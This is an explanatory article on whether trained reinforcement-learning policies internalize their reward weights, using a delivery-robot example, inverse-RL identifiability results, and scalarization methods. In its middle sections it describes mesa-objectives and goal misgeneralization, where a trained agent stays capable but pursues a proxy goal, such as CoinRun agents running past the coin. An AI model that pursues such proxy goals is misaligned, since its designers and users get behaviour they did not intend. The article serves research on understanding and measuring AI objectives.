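# Whether trained policies internalize the objective weights used to train them

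## What it means for a policy to internalize reward weights

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, a scoring rule grades the results, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to make well-scored behaviour more likely. Designers usually care about more than one thing, so they often write several scores, multiply each by a number that sets how much it counts, and add the results. These numbers are the reward weights. The trained program may pursue the weighted sum in any setting, or it may have learned habits that scored well in the training settings but have no particular connection with the weights elsewhere. The two can look the same during training.

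### Weighted rewards

Suppose a robot delivers parcels across a town. Its *policy* is the function, computed by a neural network, that takes in the robot's observations (a map, a camera image, the battery level) and gives a probability for each possible action. The *reward* is a numerical score for each step. The *return* is the total reward over a trip, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ just below 1. The *training distribution* is the range of towns, loads and weather the robot meets during training, and how often it meets each.

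The designer wants quick deliveries and low electricity bills. One reward component, r1, is −1 for every minute on the road, and the other, r2, is −1 for every unit of energy. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual notation. Each policy π has a *return vector*, V = E[r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + ...], where r(t) is the pair of rewards at step t. V lists the expected discounted total of each component. In *linear scalarization*, a linear utility turns this vector into a single number, w1·V1 + w2·V2, with positive weights that sum to 1. Because sums and expectations are linear, the designer can get the same result by combining the rewards at each step, as w1·r1 + w2·r2, and using an algorithm built for a single reward.

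Suppose the training town has two routes to a customer. The hill road takes 10 minutes and 30 units of energy, and the canal path takes 16 minutes and 18 units. The hill road is faster and the canal path uses less energy, so if these are the only options, both lie on the *Pareto front*, the set of return vectors that no policy can improve on one objective without loss on another. With weights w = (0.8, 0.2) on time and energy, and ignoring discounting, the hill road scores −14 and the canal path −16.4, so training favours the hill road. With w = (0.5, 0.5), the scores are −20 and −17, so training favours the canal path. The hill road is the best route whenever w1, the weight on time, is above 2/3, so the designer can change the weights within that range without changing the best route.

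Hayes and colleagues warn of this unevenness. An engineer who doubles the reward for a power plant's output, for example, should not expect the output to double. They also describe how engineers commonly choose weights: they try some, train the policy, watch the result, and adjust the weights until the behaviour is acceptable. Weights chosen this way reflect what produced acceptable behaviour in the training environment, rather than a considered judgement of how much energy a minute is worth.

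A *fixed-weight policy* is trained under one setting of w, which the robot never observes. The numbers 0.8 and 0.2 are in the designer's training script and affect the network only through updates that make some actions more likely and others less. If the designer's priorities change, someone has to retrain the robot. To avoid retraining, researchers have looked for a single network that can produce a good policy for any weights. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this shift in its review of the field.

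Such a network computes a *preference-conditioned policy*. It receives w as an input, along with the map and the camera image, and is trained under many settings of w. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. The training program typically draws a new weight vector for each episode and feeds it to the network. It uses the same vector to combine the advantages (estimates of how much better than expected an action turned out on each objective) into the single number used to update the network. For comparison, the researchers also trained networks that did not receive the drawn weights as input. These networks can only learn one compromise for the whole range, which with linear weights amounts to training on the average weights.

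For either type of policy, *internalization* means that its choices depend on the training weights in a way that carries over to new situations. A fixed-weight robot has internalized its weights if training it on (0.5, 0.5) instead would have changed its choices in towns it has never seen, in the direction those weights imply. The rival explanation is that the policy has learned *heuristics*, rules from situation to action ("take the hill road", "coast on the way down") that work in training without weighing outcomes.

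### Three claims about the robot

The statement that the robot has learned to count a minute as much as four units of energy could mean several things. The *score claim* is that the policy earns a high weighted return under w on the training distribution. The *behaviour claim* is that one set of weights explains the policy's choices across many environments, including some outside training. The *mechanism claim* is that the network represents the trade-off between time and energy and uses that representation to choose.

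*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws a closely related distinction. It separates the base objective, which the training process uses to select among networks, from the behavioral objective, which the trained system appears to optimize. Some trained networks may themselves search through options and rank them, and the paper calls the criterion such a network uses its mesa-objective. In the paper's account, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its inputs and outputs alone. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person selected it for that purpose, but the cap itself does no optimizing. The mechanism claim is somewhat broader than the paper's concept of a mesa-objective, since a network could include a weight on energy use in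 its estimates of how good each road is without running a search.

Training return is evidence only about the score claim. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then earn the same score, so training return cannot show which goal the agent learned. A high score does not even show that a preference-conditioned agent uses its weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues compared agents in a multiplayer battle game on expected utility, a standard measure of how well a set of solutions serves a range of preferences. They found that an ordinary agent with no access to the weights reached 2.31, while the agent that received them reached 1.69.

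Retraining under a changed objective gives different evidence. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), transformer networks trained on a reward for the final outcome came closest to a strategy that plans to the end of the task, while those trained on a reward for one-step progress came closest to a strategy that looks one step ahead. So the objective shaped the networks' behavior. But a policy that hadn't internalized its objective would also learn different heuristics under a different one. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to test the retrained policies in new situations.

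To test the behaviour claim, the experimenter fits weights to the robot's choices in some towns and checks whether they predict its choices in others. The set of candidate goals has to be narrow, because a loose enough objective fits any behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards taking the actions it takes. The weights that fit best may also differ from the training weights. A robot trained on (0.8, 0.2) might behave everywhere like an optimizer of (0.95, 0.05), which also prefers the hill road in the training town. The behaviour claim would then hold, though the robot would not have internalized the weights its designer wrote. How precisely choices can determine the weights is a separate problem.

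Testing the mechanism claim requires intervening on the network's internal signals. A network may carry a signal that tracks the reward weight on energy use without using it, so the experimenter has to alter the signal and see whether the choice of route shifts as the altered weight implies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level. The critic, which estimates how good a situation is, gave its highest values to positions at the wall. But when the experimenters made the wall permeable, the actor, which picks the moves, carried on through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have led to the wrong prediction that the agent would stop at the wall.

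### What an optimizer and a bundle of heuristics would do

The behaviour claim is meaningful because the two explanations predict different behaviour in some cases. The table compares an idealized optimizer, which works out the consequences of its options and chooses the one with the best weighted sum, with a robot that uses only heuristics.

| Change | Optimizer of the weights | Bundle of heuristics |
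|---|---|---|
| **Layout:** the hill road now costs 50 units of energy | Compares −18 with −16.4 and moves to the canal path | Stays on the hill road, or follows the rule for whatever familiar situation looks most similar |
| **Input weights:** (0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.5, 0.5) in the original town | Moves to the canal path if it receives w; a fixed-weight policy has no such input and does not change | May respond near weights that were common in training, and jump, stall or ignore the input elsewhere; a fixed-weight policy does not change |
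| **Rewards separate:** the shortest street, which in training always saved both time and energy, is now steep | Weighs the minutes saved against the extra energy | Goes on taking the shortest street |
| **No influence:** every trip now drains the battery by the same amount | Drops energy from the comparison and takes the quickest route | Goes on avoiding hills and coasting, and loses minutes by it |

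These predictions assume that the robot can observe the change and can still drive. Even a perfect optimizer could not account for a slope that no sensor or map reveals. If the robot stalls at the first unfamiliar junction, that is a failure of capability and little evidence of what the robot was pursuing.

The table simplifies the case of separating rewards. If time and energy always rose and fell together in training, every choice of weights ranked the routes in the same order, so training did not favour a weight of 0.8 over 0.2. The robot could learn to plan competently but minimize only travel time. Time would then be a *proxy goal*, one that calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal. Such an agent fits neither column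 of the table, because it does weigh outcomes, but by the wrong measure.

MacDermott and colleagues give a formal version of the no-influence case. They score a policy by how much better its decisions can be predicted by assuming it optimizes some utility function than by chance, and they prove that the score is zero for any utility that the decisions cannot affect. If every trip drains the battery equally, a robot that still creeps along the canal scores zero for pursuing low energy use, though its route choice can still show how much it pursues speed.

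Psychologists developed tests of this kind for animals long before anyone applied the question to neural networks. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call behaviour goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what an action leads to and if the animal wants that outcome when it chooses. Experimenters test whether the animal wants the outcome by devaluing it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, for example, mice had 45 minutes to fill up on the flavour they had been earning, and were then tested with a lever that delivered nothing. Mice with little training pressed less than they did after eating a different flavour. Experimenters test for knowledge of consequences by making the outcome equally available with and without a lever press, which leads a goal-directed animal to press less while a habitual one keeps pressing.

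Devaluation corresponds roughly to the change of weights in the table, and the free outcome to the loss of influence. The tests can fail. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for a version of the test in which responding prevented the reward. It adds that researchers have struggled to reproduce in people the shift from goal-directed action to habit that long training produces in animals.

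### Cases in between

Dolan and Dayan treat goal-directed and habitual control as the ends of what is probably a spectrum, and there are computational schemes that pass some of the tests in the table and fail others. One is the *successor representation*, a stored table of how often, and how soon, the robot can expect to visit each place from where it stands. *Reward Bases* gives the derivation. Let T hold the probabilities of moving from place to place under the current policy, and let r hold the reward at each place. The values of all places are then

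V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + ... = (I + γT + γ²T² + ...)r = Mr.

With two weighted rewards this becomes V = w1·Mr1 + w2·Mr2. A robot that stores M and the two reward tables can revalue every street as soon as the weights change, without exploring the town again. If a bridge closes, however, T changes, and the robot would go wrong because its stored M is out of date. Its response to new weights is also imperfect, because M describes where the old policy would take it. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites experiments in which people show a similar pattern, with particular difficulty when the transitions change.

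Experimenters can test the two abilities separately. In the task used in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants learned two sequences of three images, each ending in a reward of a different size. In one condition the experimenters later swapped the rewards, and in the other they swapped the third images, so that the same path led to a different ending. Both changes reverse which starting image is better, but a learner with a stored successor table can adapt to swapped rewards much more easily than to swapped images.

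Trained networks can also internalize an objective only in part. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, and found that the agents mostly ran past a coin placed elsewhere. They still missed it less often than an agent that could not see coins would have, so the coin had some influence on their behavior. Agents missed the coin far less often when it was placed at random in 2% of training levels. A delivery robot could easily be similar, planning its route by something close to the weighted sum but braking and cornering by rote.

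### Editing the reward after training

Suppose electricity prices rise, and the designer changes the weights in the training script from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5) while the robot is out on its rounds. The robot will keep taking the hill road. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that a system's actions no longer depend on the base objective once training has finished. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) similarly distinguish interventions made before a system settles its policy, to which the policy can adapt, from those made afterwards. Their example is a thermostat whose heater somebody has rewired to cool the room. The thermostat does not adapt, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. By the same reasoning, they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

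The robot's unchanged behaviour after the edit is therefore no evidence that it runs on heuristics. A perfect optimizer with a weight of four units per minute stored in its network would also take the hill road, because the new numbers never reach it. With the mice, by contrast, a full stomach changed what the food was worth to them at the moment of choice. If the designer restarts training with the new weights, the robot's behaviour may well change, but that would show that the learning algorithm responds to the reward, not that the old policy weighed anything.

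A preference-conditioned policy takes the reward weights as input, so it can respond when they change. De las Heras Molins and colleagues ran an agent through 1,000 steps of Tetris and changed its input weights halfway. The weights were first split evenly between dropping pieces quickly and scoring combinations, then placed entirely on rotating pieces. Without retraining, the agent began to rotate pieces noticeably more often after a short delay, which the researchers attributed to the memory layer in its network.

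## What behaviour can reveal about the weights

An observer can watch a trained policy's choices and estimate its return vector, but has to infer the weights. Even if the policy perfectly optimizes some weighted sum, its choices are usually consistent with a range of weights. The width of that range depends on the options the environment offers.

### One policy, many weights

Suppose the delivery robot earns points for speed and points for saving energy, so that more is better on both. One town allows three policies, with return vectors (10, 0), (7, 6) and (0, 10). If w1 is the weight on speed and 1 − w1 the weight on saving energy, the weighted returns are:

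- fast policy: 10·w1
- middle policy: 7·w1 + 6·(1 − w1) = 6 + w1
- frugal policy: 10·(1 − w1) = 10 − 10·w1

The middle policy beats the fast one when w1 is below 2/3 and the frugal one when w1 is above 4/11 (about 0.36). An optimizer therefore picks the middle policy for every weight between 4/11 and 2/3, and an observer who sees that choice cannot tell where in the range the weight lies. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) call such boundaries *corner weights* in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. A policy that is optimal for one weight between two neighbouring corner weights is optimal for every weight between them.

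Training in this town also does not push a robot that has settled on a weight of 0.65 towards a nominal weight of 0.4, because both weights favour the middle policy.

A second town offers the robot (7, 6) or (9, 3). The weighted returns are 6 + w1 and 3 + 6·w1, which are equal at w1 = 0.6. If the robot takes (7, 6), its weight lies between 4/11 and 0.6. If it takes (9, 3), its weight lies between 0.6 and 2/3, which is less than a quarter of the original range. In general, when one option gains a points of speed and loses b points of energy saving relative to the other, the choice flips at w1 = b/(a + b), here 3/5. An experimenter can therefore build a town whose choice flips in the middle of the remaining range, so that either choice halves it. Five such choices after the first town would shrink the range from 0.30 to under 0.01.

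All this assumes that the robot applies the same weights in every town, which is the point in dispute. But the experimenter can test that assumption. Suppose the best option in a third town changes when the weight passes 0.8, and the robot takes the option that is best above 0.8. No single weight fits both that choice and the middle policy in the first town. Even a single choice can be inconsistent with linear weights. If a town offers only (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), no weighted sum favours (4, 4), because it always scores 4 and one of the other two always scores at least 5.

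### A test for families of policies

Researchers often have a family of policies to compare, either because they trained one policy for each setting of the weights or because they can vary the weights that a preference-conditioned policy receives. Write v_w for the return vector of the policy for weights w. If each policy is optimal for its own weights, then it must do at least as well under those weights as any other policy in the family:

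w·v_w ≥ w·v_w′

w′·v_w′ ≥ w′·v_w

Adding the two lines and collecting the terms on one side gives

(w − w′)·(v_w − v_w′) ≥ 0.

In the first town, for example, raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the weights by (0.2, −0.2) and the optimal returns by (3, −6). The dot product of these changes is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8.

With two objectives, the inequality limits how each return can change. The weights sum to 1, so if the speed weight rises by d, the energy weight falls by d. The inequality then requires the change in the speed return to be at least as large as the change in the energy return, counting falls as negative. The returns cannot both rise, because the new policy would then beat the old one on both objectives, and the old one could not have been optimal for its weights. They cannot both fall either, because the new policy would then not be optimal for its own weights. So the speed return must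 rise or stay the same, and the energy return must fall or stay the same.

With three objectives, the prediction can fail even for perfect optimizers. Suppose the designer adds a reward for gentle handling of parcels, and the robot can choose between returns of (6, 10, 0) and (4, 0, 10) for speed, energy and handling. Under weights (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) these score 8.2 and 1.8, so the robot takes the first. Under (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) they score 2.8 and 7.2, so it takes the second. The weight on speed rose, but the speed return fell from 6 to 4 because the much larger shift in weight from energy to handling determined the choice.

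A researcher can avoid this by raising one weight and keeping the others in the same ratio. Only the ratios of the weights affect the best policy, so the change is equivalent to adding d to the first weight and leaving the others unchanged. The difference w − w′ is then (d, 0, 0), and the first return cannot fall. The other returns can still rise or fall. For example, if two options have returns (0, 4, 10) and (10, 6, 0), moving from weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) switches the best choice from the first option to the second. The second return, energy, rises from 4 to 6 even though its weight halves.

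A researcher can check the inequality without knowing the best achievable return. Suppose that in the second town a robot trained at w1 = 0.5 takes (9, 3) and one trained at 0.7 takes (7, 6). The product is 0.2·(−2) + (−0.2)·3 = −1, so at least one of them is not optimizing its training weights there. Robots can also pass the test without both optimizing their training weights. If both take (7, 6), the product is zero and they pass, although an optimizer with a weight of 0.7 would have taken (9, 3).

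Checking the two inequalities separately is stricter than checking their sum. Suppose a robot trained at 0.5 earns (5, 5) and one trained at 0.7 earns (9, 4). The sum is 1, which passes, but under equal weights the second robot scores 6.5 and the first only 5, so the inequality for the first robot fails. A researcher who has measured both return vectors should therefore score each policy under both sets of weights, using enough trips to rule out chance differences.

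### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

So far the observer has known the two reward components and looked only for the weights. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the more general problem of working backwards from behaviour to a reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Let R list the reward at each place, T the probabilities of moving from place to place under the policy, and T_a the same probabilities when the robot takes action a. With M as the table of expected discounted visits from the successor representation, the policy is optimal exactly when

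(T − T_a)·M·R ≥ 0 for every action a.

M·R gives the value of each place, so the condition means that no single departure from the policy, followed by a return to it, would lead to a more valuable place on average. Because the condition is linear in R, if R is w1·r1 + w2·r2, each pairing of a place with an alternative action gives one linear inequality in the weights. Together, these inequalities limit the weights to a range, as in the first town.

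R = 0 always satisfies the condition, with equality everywhere. A reward that is the same for every action and outcome makes all behaviour optimal, so every policy is optimal for some reward. If rewards can depend on actions, a reward of 1 for whatever a deterministic policy does and 0 otherwise also makes that policy optimal, which is a version of the loose objective that MacDermott and colleagues warned about. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the constant-reward example fails for agents that maximize reward plus *entropy*, a measure of how varied their choices are. Such an agent would choose at random under a constant reward, so a consistent preference for one route rules out a constant reward.

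Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, because it scales every score without changing their order. Weights of (4, 1) and (0.8, 0.2) therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the same is true of adding a constant to the reward of every state, but in their setting agents collect reward forever. If a trip ends at the customer's door, adding a large enough constant to the reward for every minute on the road would make it optimal for the robot to delay its arrival.

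*Potential-based shaping* is less obvious. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the robot moves from s to s′. Over a whole trip these additions cancel in pairs:

(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + ... = −Φ(s0),

provided that Φ is zero where trips end. The total depends only on the starting point, so every route gains or loses the same amount. For example, Φ could be minus the distance to the customer, measured in blocks. The robot then gets a bonus for each block closer and a penalty for each block further away. If the discount is negligible and the customer is 10 blocks away, the bonuses and penalties come to 10 points by any route. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

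Designers often add shaping terms to the training reward to speed up learning, and they weight them like any other component. If a component is pure shaping, its weight has no effect on optimal behaviour, so it can't be recovered by observing an optimal policy.

The values of the weights also depend on how the designer defines the components. If the designer switches to an energy unit half the size, r2 doubles, and w2 must halve relative to w1 to keep the same trade-off. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proves a related equivalence for rewards learned from comparisons. When the weights are close to uniform, weighting transformed rewards by one vector gives the same result as weighting the original rewards by another.

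### Mistakes and extra environments as evidence

An optimal policy reveals less about its reward than a policy that makes mistakes in a regular way. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that an optimal policy, even one that gives every optimal action some probability, determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. It therefore doesn't show how much better those actions are than the others. A *Boltzmann-rational* policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β·A), where A is the action's advantage and β sets how sharply the policy favours better actions. If β is known, these probabilities determine the reward up to potential-based shaping and changes that move reward between an action's possible results while keeping its average the same.

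Suppose the robot chooses among the first town's three policies in this way once a day, with β = 1. At w1 = 0.5 the fast, middle and frugal policies score 5, 6.5 and 5, so the robot picks the middle policy about 4.5 times as often as the fast one. At w1 = 0.6 the scores are 6, 6.6 and 4, and the ratio falls to about 1.8. A perfect optimizer would pick the middle policy every day in both cases, so the observer could not tell the two weights apart without the robot's mistakes. If β is also unknown, the observer can add the ratio of middle to frugal choices. The logarithm of the middle-to-fast ratio is β·(6 − 9·w1), and that of the middle-to-frugal ratio is β·(11·w1 − 4), which gives two equations for the two unknowns, β and w1.

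These results assume unlimited data and an observer who correctly models the demonstrator's mistakes. Skalse and colleagues caution that real demonstrators are rarely exactly optimal or exactly Boltzmann-rational. Training with an entropy bonus added to the reward pushes the network towards the assumed pattern. But a network may also choose a worse option because it misinterpreted its input, and an observer who treats that choice as a mild preference will infer the wrong weights.

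Extra environments are a more dependable source of information. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity comes from scaling the reward or adding a constant to it. These changes don't affect behaviour in any of the environments they consider, and they argue that an observer can ignore them. *Experimental* ambiguity arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is slightly rewarding too and the agent passes through it when that doesn't lengthen the route. When the experimenters move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y.

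Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions move the agent between states can find the rewards of d states to within ε, up to scaling and an added constant, using a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε). The method first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. It then lets the agent either stay in some other state or gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches. This is the halving procedure from the delivery towns, run for many states at once.

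*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) finds that behaviour in two environments is typically enough to identify the reward, up to a constant, of an agent that maximizes reward plus entropy. The environments must differ enough that no shaping term other than a constant fits the behaviour in both. Behaviour under two different discount factors can also be enough, because shaping depends on the discount factor γ.

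A reward learned in one environment may be unreliable in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on where an action leads, a learned reward that fits the first environment perfectly may take any average value for the actions whose effects have changed. If enough of them have changed, the learned reward guarantees nothing about the new environment. Searching only for the weights on known components removes most of this freedom, because with two components only one number is unknown. But this requires assuming that the robot cares about time and energy. If it has instead learned to follow wide streets, for example, the best-fitting weight will describe how wide streets happen to relate to speed in the towns tested.

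### Recovering known weights

Experimenters can check these methods directly by applying them to agents whose rewards they already know. Amin and Singh did this with simulated optimal agents in mazes of 10 by 10 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing, and the observer had to infer all 100 values from the agent's complete policy. They measured error as the largest mistake on any square. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes and with the method's settings tuned. When the observer chose each new maze to rule out as many remaining rewards as possible, the error fell to 0.27 after 25 mazes. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random still had an error of 0.97 after 25 mazes, a level the selective method had reached after 16.

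Those agents had no weights that traded off reward components, and they were optimizers by construction. Lu and colleagues worked with agents trained by reinforcement learning under known reward weights. Two of their three methods come from inverse reinforcement learning with a reward that is a weighted sum of components. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the general approach as finding weights under which an optimal agent would earn the same expected total of each component as the observed agent. One method guesses weights at random, trains a new agent under them, compares its returns with the demonstration and tries again. The other adjusts each weight according to the gap in the corresponding return.

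Lu and colleagues propose a third method, which avoids the repeated training. They train an agent over many settings of the weights, record its behaviour for each setting, and train a second network to predict the weights from that behaviour. They deliberately include second-best actions in half of the recorded demonstrations.

Their simplest environment is a version of Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine trades time against the value of the treasure it reaches. Ten treasures correspond to ten optimal policies, so the many possible weights lead to only ten kinds of behaviour. The new method put 100% of the weights in the correct range, which Lu and colleagues report as 20% better than the random search and 42% better than the stepwise adjustment. The two older methods did well where a treasure was best for a wide range of weights, but badly in the middle, where the ranges are narrow.

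The other two environments have five and six objectives, and the researchers did not know the boundaries of the weight ranges, so they measured error as the squared difference between the returns earned under the estimated weights and those earned under the true ones. In a traffic game, the new method's error was about 95% lower than the random search's and 98% lower than the stepwise adjustment's. In a game of collecting items beside another agent, it was about 75% lower than both. One of the weights in that game was negative when the agent was meant to compete, and the random search failed to detect this. These figures are relative, so they rank the methods but do not show how much error remains in the weights.

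The results show that training weights can be inferred from behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about whether the agent internalizes them. The prediction network learns from the same weight-conditioned agent whose weights it later infers, in the same environment. It could infer them equally well if the agent had a separate habit for each setting of the weights. In Amin and Singh's mazes, by contrast, the agent has the same reward in every maze because the experimenters built it that way. A stronger test would combine the two approaches by inferring a trained network's objective weights from its behaviour in some environments and using them to predict its choices in others.

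### Jumps, plateaus and a smooth alternative

Under linear scalarization, an optimal policy responds unevenly to changes in its weights. In the first delivery town, the robot behaves the same way at every weight from 0.37 to 0.66. Between 0.66 and 0.67, its returns jump from (7, 6) to (10, 0), and it loses all its energy savings. At exactly 2/3, the fast policy, the middle policy and any random mixture of them are equally good, so the weights alone do not determine the returns. A policy may therefore be using its weights even if a small change in them has no effect, and a sudden change in behaviour is not evidence of a defect.

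Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, study a different way to combine objectives that avoids the jumps. *Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization* scores a return vector f by

u(f, w) = −τ·log( Σ exp( w_k·(I_k − f_k)/τ ) ),

where the sum runs over the objectives k. I_k is a number at least as high as the best achievable return on objective k, and τ is a positive smoothing parameter. The difference I_k − f_k is the shortfall on that objective. When τ is small, the score depends almost entirely on the largest weighted shortfall, so the policy cannot make up for a terrible result on one objective with an excellent one on another.

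The table shows both methods applied to the first town, with I = (10, 10), τ = 0.1, and random mixtures of the three policies allowed.

| Weight on speed | Best returns, linear | Best returns, smooth Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | (7, 6) | (5.4, 6.9) |
| 0.50 | (7, 6) | (6.4, 6.3) |
| 0.66 | (7, 6) | (7.46, 5.08) |
| 0.67 | (10, 0) | (7.52, 4.96) |
| 0.80 | (10, 0) | (8.4, 3.2) |

Kubo and colleagues prove that every set of positive weights has exactly one best return vector, and that this vector lies on the Pareto front. Intuitively, if two different vectors tied for best, their midpoint would usually score higher than either. The only exception is when all the weighted shortfalls differ by the same amount, but then one vector is better on every objective, so the two do not tie. Kubo and colleagues also prove that the best return vector is *Lipschitz continuous* in the weights, which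 means that a small change in weights moves the returns by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, where every state has some chance of being the starting state and policies may choose at random. The continuity result also requires every weight to stay above a fixed positive minimum. It concerns returns, so several policies may still achieve the same best vector. Kubo and colleagues built neural-network versions of their method but offer no theoretical analysis for networks, where I_k is usually unknown and the program has to estimate it. The theorem therefore describes what an ideal policy would do under this objective. A trained preference-conditioned network's returns may still change abruptly, or not change at all, as the objective weights vary.

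Continuity also doesn't guarantee that an observer can recover the weights from the returns. In the delivery town with τ = 0.1, the smooth method still picks exactly (7, 6) for all weights between about 0.560 and 0.577, though this range is far narrower than the linear one.

An observer who assumes the wrong formula can misjudge the weights even more. At weights of 0.66 and 0.80, the smooth method mixes the fast and middle policies in different proportions. An observer who assumed linear scalarization would infer a weight of 2/3 for both robots, because under that formula such a mixture is optimal only at exactly 2/3.

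## Arguments about whether training instils the weights

Training can affect a fixed-weight policy only by adjusting its network's parameters. Researchers disagree about whether millions of these adjustments produce mostly habits or a system that works out which actions will score well. They usually argue about reward in general, but each position also implies something about how a trained policy will trade one reward against another.

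### One update with two rewards

*Policy-gradient* methods change the network so that actions with good results become more likely. After the robot acts, the training program estimates the action's advantage A, and each parameter θ changes by

Δθ = α · A · ∂log π(a|s)/∂θ.

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to action a in situation s, and α is a small step size. The last factor measures how the logarithm of that probability changes with the parameter. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With two rewards and linear scalarization, the advantage is A = w1·A1 + w2·A2.

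Suppose an untrained robot splits its trips evenly between the hill road (10 minutes, 30 units of energy) and the canal path (16 minutes, 18 units), so its average trip takes 13 minutes and uses 24 units. A trip over the hill is 3 minutes better than average and 6 units worse, so A1 = 3 and A2 = −6. The combined advantage of the hill road is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2 under weights (0.8, 0.2) and −1.5 under (0.5, 0.5).

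Suppose also that the network has a single parameter θ, a score for the hill road relative to the canal path, and picks the hill road with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the last factor in the update is 0.5 after a hill trip. With a step size of 0.1, weights of (0.8, 0.2) raise θ by 0.06, which increases the probability of picking the hill road from 50% to 51.5%. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) lower θ by 0.075, which reduces the probability from 50% to 48.1%.

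The weights therefore set the size and sign of the change. At (0.7, 0.3) the advantage of the hill road is 0.3, a quarter of its value at (0.8, 0.2), so the robot learns more slowly. But after enough updates both robots take the hill road almost every time, so their behavior differs little despite their different weights. Many training programs also rescale the advantages before each update, which can change how much each reward influences it.

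The network never receives w, A1 or A2. A single reward with an advantage of 1.2 would have changed θ by the same 0.06. The trade-off between minutes and energy appears only in the pattern of updates across many situations. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), one minute counts as much as four units of energy. A shortcut that saves a minute but uses three extra units improves the score by 0.2, and one that saves a minute but uses five extra units lowers it by 0.2. If the training towns contain many such shortcuts, updates can push the network, without its being given the threshold, towards accepting those that use fewer than four extra units per minute saved and refusing those that use more.

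So a network can learn a trade-off that it never receives as an input. But it hasn't necessarily learned one just because the weights scale every update, since the update strengthens whatever signals contributed to the choice. Suppose the robot's score for the hill road is a·F + b·B. F is 1 if the map shows the hill road as the faster route and −1 if not, and B is 1 if it is the wider route and −1 if not. In the training town the hill road is both faster and wider, so a and b rise by the same amount after every trip. In a new town where the hill road is faster but narrower, the two terms cancel and the robot chooses at random, because updates scaled by the reward weights strengthened its tendency to take wide roads as much as its tendency to save time.

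### Reward as reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues from this mechanism that reward need not become a trained agent's goal. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments, the robot's network is probably processing the trash, the can and its own arm, so the updates strengthen rules such as grabbing trash in the centre of its view. Even if the robot later understands that the button triggers these updates, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a computation aimed at getting the button pressed. He responds to the suggestion that an early agent might put trash away to get reward by saying that it might just as well do so to see a blue wall, if the room happens to be blue.

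Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not primarily value the reward signal. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it earns a lot of reward and would also reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He also argues that reward works as a schedule that determines which tendencies grow in the network, rather than expressing how good outcomes are.

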